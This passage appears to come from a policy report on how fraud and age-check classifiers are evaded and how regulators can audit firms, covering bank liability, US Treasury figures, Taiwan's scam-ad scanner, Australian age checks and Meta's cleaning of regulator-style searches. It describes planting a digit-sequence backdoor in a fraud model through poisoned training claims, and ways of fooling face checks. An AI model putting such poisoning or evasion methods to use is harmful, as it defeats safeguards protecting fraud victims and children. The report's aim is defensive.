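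A rule that makes a firm bear some of the losses from fraud gives it a financial reason to find out which defences work. Suppose one evasion trick costs a bank's customers £2 million a year, and finding and fixing the weakness would cost £300,000. If customers bear all the losses, the fix saves the bank nothing on refunds, but if the bank has to refund half, it saves £1 million in a year, which is £700,000 more than it spent. The bank then has a reason to test for evasion even if no regulator requires it, provided it can tell which losses evasion caused.

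Liability can also make a bank too cautious. Suppose that blocking an honest £1,000 payment costs the bank £20 in staff time and lost business, and the customer £30 in inconvenience. The number of honest payments worth blocking to stop one more scam is the loss from a missed scam divided by the cost of a wrongful block.

| Who bears the £1,000 loss | Honest payments the bank would block to stop one more scam |
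|---|---|
| The customer | 0 |
| The sending bank bears half | 25 |
| The sending bank bears all of it | 50 |
| Best number, counting everyone's costs | 20 |

A bank with no liability has no financial reason to block the scam, while a bank with full liability blocks too many honest payments because it ignores the customer's £30. Half liability comes closest in this example, but only because of the numbers chosen. Making the bank bear the cost of its false alarms, for example by compensating customers for unjustified delays, is a more direct remedy.

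The schemes differ in how strongly they push banks towards over-blocking. In Britain, banks can hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Australia protects firms from being sued for disrupting a suspected scam for up to 28 days while they investigate, provided they act in good faith and proportionately. Both measures make it easier to stop a scam when the evidence is incomplete, but they also give firms less reason to avoid inconveniencing honest people. The EU's rule that an unusual payment isn't suspicious by itself has the opposite effect.

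A firm can also reduce its liability without improving its classifier, by closing the accounts of customers it thinks likely to fall for scams. A rule that covers only some scams encourages the firm to concentrate on those. Under the EU regulation, for example, a bank has more reason to stop criminals from faking its phone number than to detect payments to fake investment advisers. Some of its work may still protect both groups of victims, since a payment classifier often has data only on the transfer to a new recipient, not on what the scammer told the customer.

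The EU regulation combines the two approaches. In *The strategic impact of PSD3 and PSR* (Ifrim, 2026), the lawyer Scott McInnes says it will tie liability more closely to whether firms have met their preventive duties. That link will do little about evasion as long as a bank can meet its duty by showing that it ran a check. The European Banking Authority could strengthen the link by requiring banks to measure recall and false positives under attack, at the thresholds they use in operation, while letting them choose the model.

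## When regulators depend on classifiers and company data

A regulator that required banks to report their recall under attack would still have to trust the banks' figures. Some public agencies already run fraud classifiers themselves, and fraudsters can try to evade these as they would a bank's. Other agencies enforce rules that work only if private firms' classifiers are effective. Still others judge a firm using data or search tools that the firm controls, so the firm may be able to improve its measured results much more than it reduces the harm.

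### How much of the Treasury's $4 billion came from machine learning

The US Treasury pays out more than $6.9 trillion a year for the federal government. It said it prevented or recovered over $4 billion in fraud and improper payments in fiscal 2024, up from $652.7 million the year before. Government Executive's *AI tools helped Treasury recover billions in fraud and improper payments* (2024) gives the department's breakdown.

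| Source of the saving | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning to catch cheque fraud | $1.0bn | 24% |
| Identifying and prioritising high-risk transactions | $2.5bn | 60% |
| Risk-based screening | $0.5bn | 12% |
| More efficient payment scheduling | $0.18bn | 4% |

The Treasury explicitly credits machine learning only with the first amount. Machine learning may have contributed to the second, but the department declined to give details. The $4 billion total also includes honest mistakes, some made by the government. Miller cites the whole total as proof that AI-driven fraud analytics work, but the breakdown doesn't support that claim.

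The saving from cheque fraud did not grow the following year. *Statement of Renata Miskell* (Miskell, 2026), testimony to Congress for the Treasury, puts it at over $1.9 billion for fiscal 2024 and 2025 combined, which leaves about $0.9 billion for 2025. Thieves may have learned to evade the model, or they may have stolen fewer cheques. The figures don't show which, because they leave out undetected fraud. The savings are also small compared with total federal losses. *Fraud and Improper Payments*, testimony by Thomas, chief scientist of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives the GAO's estimate that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year.

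Much of the Treasury's other screening matches data. Its Do Not Pay service compares payees with lists of dead people, ineligible companies and invalid bank accounts. This matching produces no score that a fraudster could push below a threshold, but a fraudster who has stolen a living person's identity will pass. The Treasury is therefore adding a check that the bank account belongs to the payee. Until recently, the larger weakness was that agencies hardly used the service. In fiscal 2024, only 4% of federal programmes had completed the legal steps needed to use all its databases.

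Thomas reports that the Small Business Administration screened its early pandemic loans with fixed rules and no AI, and identified $4.7 billion that had gone to ineligible borrowers or unauthorised uses. The agency also used machine learning to clear batches of flagged loans that the model rated low-risk. This saves reviewers time, but a fraudster whose loan has been flagged by the rules can still escape review if the model gives it a low enough score.

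### Who can game an agency's model

People who deal with an agency may try to influence its models without committing outright fraud. *Government by Algorithm* (2020), a report by the law professor David Engstrom and three colleagues for the Administrative Conference of the United States, gives the example of patent applicants, who have long worded their applications to reach a unit that grants more patents. Now that software helps sort the applications, they could also add visual noise to their drawings to mislead it.

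The study also describes a model that the Securities and Exchange Commission uses to identify investment professionals who may be committing fraud. The model analyses the disclosures that firms file, so a firm that knew how it worked could add or leave out key phrases. Large firms can more easily afford analysts to work this out. Suppose 100 large firms and 100 small ones are breaking the rules, and the model catches 60 of each. If the large firms then learn which phrases to avoid and the model catches only 20 of them, small firms will make up 75% of those caught. Agencies train such models on past enforcement cases, so the next version may treat being small as a sign of guilt and miss even more large firms. Inspecting some firms at random would show the agency what its model was missing.

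ACUS lists several ways to make gaming harder, such as changing the model periodically, adding randomness or relying on traits that fraudsters can't change. These measures can make decisions harder to explain, and honest people often can't change those traits either. The study concludes that agencies must sometimes tolerate gaming, and that in some cases they would do better not to build a model.

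Contractors are a further risk. Private firms supplied a third of the 157 federal uses of AI that the study identified. The company behind the patent office's classification tool also sold services to patent applicants and advertised its experience with the office.

### Do agencies update too slowly?

Miller argues that agencies will fall behind fraudsters because they change their models slowly. Any change may require a privacy assessment, a fairness audit and a new contract, while a fraud ring can test new methods every day. Suppose a ring takes one month to find a way past each new version of a model. It can then exploit the weakness for 17 months if the agency updates the model every 18 months, but for only one month if the agency updates it every two months and each update closes the gap.

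There is some evidence that fraudsters adapt. Biometric Update's *New report warns federal fraud controls are falling behind* describes an analysis by Socure, which sells identity checks, of nearly 100 million consumer transaction records. Between November 2023 and August 2025, links between identities and email addresses in fraud cases fell by 13%, and links between identities and postal addresses fell by 10%. This suggests that fraudsters were reusing fewer details, which makes their accounts harder to connect. But the change took 21 months, so even an agency that updated its model once a year could have responded. Individual fraud rings may adapt much faster than this average.

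Agencies can also shorten some of the delays. Adding a new source of data to Do Not Pay used to take a year or more, and Miskell says it now takes a few months. A fraud ring that experiments daily still moves much faster, but a check on who owns a bank account doesn't go out of date as quickly as a model that looks for suspicious filing times.

In addition to limits on what denial letters reveal, Miller proposes that agencies attack their own models before and after deployment, protect their training data, write continuous updating into contracts, and hire people who understand these attacks. Testing should come first, because the results would show an agency how urgently it needs the other measures. Protecting the data matters partly because attackers could use it to plant a "backdoor" in the model. A fraud ring might submit many harmless-looking claims that share an unusual detail, such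 as a sequence of digits in the phone number, so that the model learns to treat any claim containing it as legitimate. An ordinary accuracy test would miss the backdoor unless some fraudulent claims in the test contained the same digits.

Continuous updating conflicts with protecting the data, since every retraining gives attackers another chance to poison it. It also conflicts with the legal reviews, which protect honest claimants. An agency could reduce both problems by getting approval for an update procedure instead of each update. Every new version would have to pass the same tests of accuracy and fairness on a trusted set of cases, and only a version that failed would need a full review. Hiring is probably the hardest proposal to carry out. Thomas reports that federal pay for digital staff is uncompetitive and that many candidates won't put up with the long hiring process.

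### What Taiwan's scanner can measure

Taiwan's government runs its own classifier to look for scam adverts on commercial platforms. In May 2024, the system inspected about 30,000 items a day and reported 5,000 to 10,000 of them as suspect, according to Roy Choudhury in *Taiwan's digital ministry uses AI to combat online fraud and deep fakes*. Scams surely didn't make up a sixth to a third of all adverts, so the system was probably searching where scams were more likely to appear.

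The number of detections has since fallen sharply. *United Against Fraud* (2026), from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, compares the worst week of 2024 with the weekly average for June 2026.

| Type of advert | Peak week in 2024 | Weekly average, June 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk financial and investment | 77,484 | 388 | 99.5% |
| Impersonation | 38,139 | 670 | 98.2% |

Comparing a peak with an average exaggerates the fall. Detections would also drop if scammers had learned to evade the scanner, but evasion alone is unlikely to explain a decline this large. If the scanner caught 80% of scam investment adverts at the peak and only 5% in June 2026, the true number would still have fallen by 92%, from about 96,900 a week to 7,760.

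Scammers may also have moved to places the scanner doesn't cover. The Taiwanese site KOCPC reports that Meta, following up on information from the government, removed over 99,000 scam posts, which are not paid adverts, from Facebook groups. An official told the Taipei Times (2025) that the government would keep training its system because fraudulent tactics kept evolving.

Reports from the public are a second source of evidence. Between September 2024 and July 2026, people sent the ministry 1,105,170 reports, and the authorities confirmed 542,082 of them as fraud. Victims and bystanders can report scams that no classifier detects, so a rise in confirmed reports while the scanner's detections stayed low would be a warning that the scanner might be missing scams.

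Platforms now train their models on the fraud patterns that the government reports to them, according to *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*, a release from September 2026. This should help them catch more scams, but it makes the scanner a worse test of the platforms, because their classifiers may come to miss the same scams it does. In the same release, the ministry presents the platforms' own removal figures as evidence of success. Meta removed 10.9 million scam adverts in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, or about 88,000 a week. Removals rise when a platform gets better at catching scam adverts, but also when scammers place more of them.

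### Age checks that platforms run

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect on 10 December 2025, depends on the platforms' ability to tell who is under 16. In the first three months, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, according to an evaluation by the online safety regulator, eSafety, summarised in Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban*. Use of social media, with or without an account, fell by only 4.4 percentage points, to 81.5%.

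Among the children who still had an account, roughly half reported that the platform never requested any proof of age, so they had no need to fool a face check. *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a test by people who had helped design the country's age-check regime. They opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16, and nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof.

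A regulator that tested only the face check would miss this failure. Suppose a platform asks half of its underage users for proof, and the check stops 80% of them. The platform then stops 40% of all its underage users. Improving the check so that it stops 99% would raise the overall figure to 49.5%. Asking everyone for proof, without improving the check, would raise it to 80%.

Some people fool the checks. A report by the campaign group Freedom House, quoted in Biometric Update's *Age assurance reshapes the internet as platform accountability gains ground*, says that Australian teenagers sometimes got round the ban by manipulating age-estimation and age-verification algorithms. In Britain, platforms had to introduce age checks for pornography and some other content in July 2025. *PC Gamer* reported that month that users could pass Discord's face check by pointing the camera at a character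 from the video game *Death Stranding*. The check asked users to move their faces to prove they were real, but the game let them change the character's expression.

Britain also plans a ban for under-16s. Ofcom, the UK regulator, has judged that four methods can tell whether someone is 16 or over: matching a photo ID, digital ID services, banking-based checks and facial age estimation. Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom publishes assessment of age assurance methods* reports that Ofcom will publish, within 12 months of the ban taking effect, research on how children get round the checks, so it has endorsed the methods before it has that evidence.

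Facial age estimation is difficult to use for enforcing a minimum age of 16, even when nobody cheats. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. A platform can set the pass mark at an estimated age of 16, or at 18 to let fewer under-16s through, and ask everyone below it for photo ID.

| Pass mark | 15-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who need photo ID |
|---|---|---|
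| 16 | 31% | 31% |
| 18 | 7% | 69% |

If the platform sets the threshold at 16 and allows three attempts, and the errors are independent, 67% of 15-year-olds will pass at least once. Raising the threshold to 18 stops most of them, but most 17-year-olds will then need ID, which some don't have.

In June 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission urged governments and platforms to use "great caution" in requiring AI detection tools or relying on them too heavily. Congress had asked it how AI could help to deal with scams and other online harms, and it responded with a report, *Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*. The FTC was concerned about errors, bias, evasion and the incentive to collect more personal data. It also called the tools largely rudimentary, which is no longer a fair description. But better accuracy doesn't remove the incentive to evade a classifier, and it can't help when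 a platform never runs the classifier.

Regulators may not discover such gaps if they depend on what platforms tell them. Meta says it has taken down more than 750,000 accounts it believed belonged to Australians under 16, but that number doesn't show how many remain. Biometric Update's *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push* (2026) reports that a law passed in September gives eSafety more power to compel platforms to hand over documents, so it no longer has to rely on the platforms' own reports.

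### Cleaning up the searches that regulators use

In December 2025, Reuters drew on internal documents to describe how Meta had responded to pressure from Japan the year before. Japanese regulators were finding obvious scams in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the adverts on its platforms, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser. Its staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used most to find scams. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms.

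Soon they found fewer than 100 such adverts in a week, and none in the last four days of that week. A prominent legislator praised the decline, and Japan did not impose the verification rules. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

Meta then used the method in other markets, including the United States, Europe and India, with a list of keywords for each country "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library so that searches show only active adverts by default and its systems recheck every advert that appears in a search. A regulator who repeats a search may therefore get a cleaner result partly because of the first search.

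Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading. He said that the company removes the adverts from its platforms altogether, and that fewer scams in the library mean fewer on the platforms. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

The deletions protected some people, as Stone says, but fewer than the search results suggest. Suppose 10,000 scam adverts are running in a country and 500 of them match the regulators' usual searches. Deleting those 500 reduces the number of scams by 5% and the number that the regulators find by 100%. Reuters doesn't report how many scam adverts remained in Japan outside the searches. The fall in user reports is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the library, but people report only the scams they recognise.

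The figures also depend on what counts as a scam. In an earlier article, Reuters reported that Singapore's police had given Meta 146 examples of scams, and that Meta's staff found that only 23% violated its policies. The rest, such as offers of 80% off a designer brand, broke the "spirit of the policy, but not the letter". If Meta counted scams by its own rules, it could report less than a quarter of the scams that the police would count.

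Firms have gamed inspections in other industries. Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution during it. Phishers similarly cloak pages from security crawlers. Meta's conduct was milder, since it actually removed the adverts it found, but in each case the inspector's behaviour was predictable enough to prepare for.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a platform that can manipulate its answers to an auditor and whose model is flexible enough to fit any data. It proves that no strategy for choosing the audit's questions can then beat random sampling at estimating properties such as whether the model accepts two groups at equal rates. *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) suggests comparing the data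 that a platform supplies to auditors with data collected from its public pages. If the platform manipulates only what it supplies, the two will differ.

### Drawing a random sample

A regulator can apply both ideas to scam adverts. Suppose 1% of the adverts that people see in a country are scams. Searches that the platform can predict may find none. A random sample of 3,000 adverts would contain about 30 scams, and the usual formula gives the margin of error:

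1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 3,000) ≈ 0.36 percentage points

The regulator could then estimate that scams make up roughly 0.6% to 1.4% of the adverts people see. If the sample contained no scams, the true share would probably be below 0.1%, whereas a keyword search that finds none gives no such limit. To halve the expected result, the platform has to halve the share of scams among all the adverts it shows, so it can't improve that result by cleaning up a few popular searches.

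The regulator should sample advert views rather than distinct adverts. If 99 honest adverts each appear 1,000 times and one scam appears 50,000 times, the scam is 1% of the adverts but 34% of the views. The sample also has to include adverts that have since disappeared. An official told the Taipei Times (2024) that about 97% of scam posts in Taiwan stayed up for no more than two days. A sample of whatever was active at the end of the month would therefore miss most of them.

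The platform must not know the sample in advance. It could keep a complete log of the adverts it shows and give the regulator a digital fingerprint of the log each day, which would reveal any later change. The regulator would then pick entries at random. To check that the log is complete, the regulator could ask volunteers to record the adverts shown on their devices. If the platform had left out 0.1% of the adverts it showed, about 10 of every 10,000 the volunteers recorded would be missing from the log.

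People still have to decide which of the sampled adverts are scams. If reviewers wrongly label 1% of the 2,970 honest adverts as scams, they will add about 30 false positives to the 30 real scams and double the estimate. At least two reviewers should therefore examine each suspected scam and open its link from an ordinary phone in case the page is cloaked. A sample of 3,000 is also too small to track gradual progress, because a fall from 1% to 0.8% could easily be chance. With 30,000 adverts in each period, the regulator would usually detect a fall of that size.

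### Questions for a supervisor

A supervisor who receives a reassuring figure, from a firm or from the agency's own system, could ask:

- Would this figure also have improved if the classifier had stopped recognising the fraud?
- Who chose the cases behind it, and could the firm have predicted the choice?
- Does it cover what people actually saw, including adverts and accounts that have since gone?
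- Whose definition of a scam does it use, and how many cases that the police or victims call scams does that definition leave out?
- How many people or payments never went through the check at all?
- What independent source, such as bank fraud reports or volunteers' devices, would reveal it if the figure were wrong?
- Who last tried to evade the system, and how long did it take to fix what they found?
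- How many honest people does the system flag, and how can they challenge the decision?
- Does the contractor that built the system also work for anyone it is supposed to check?
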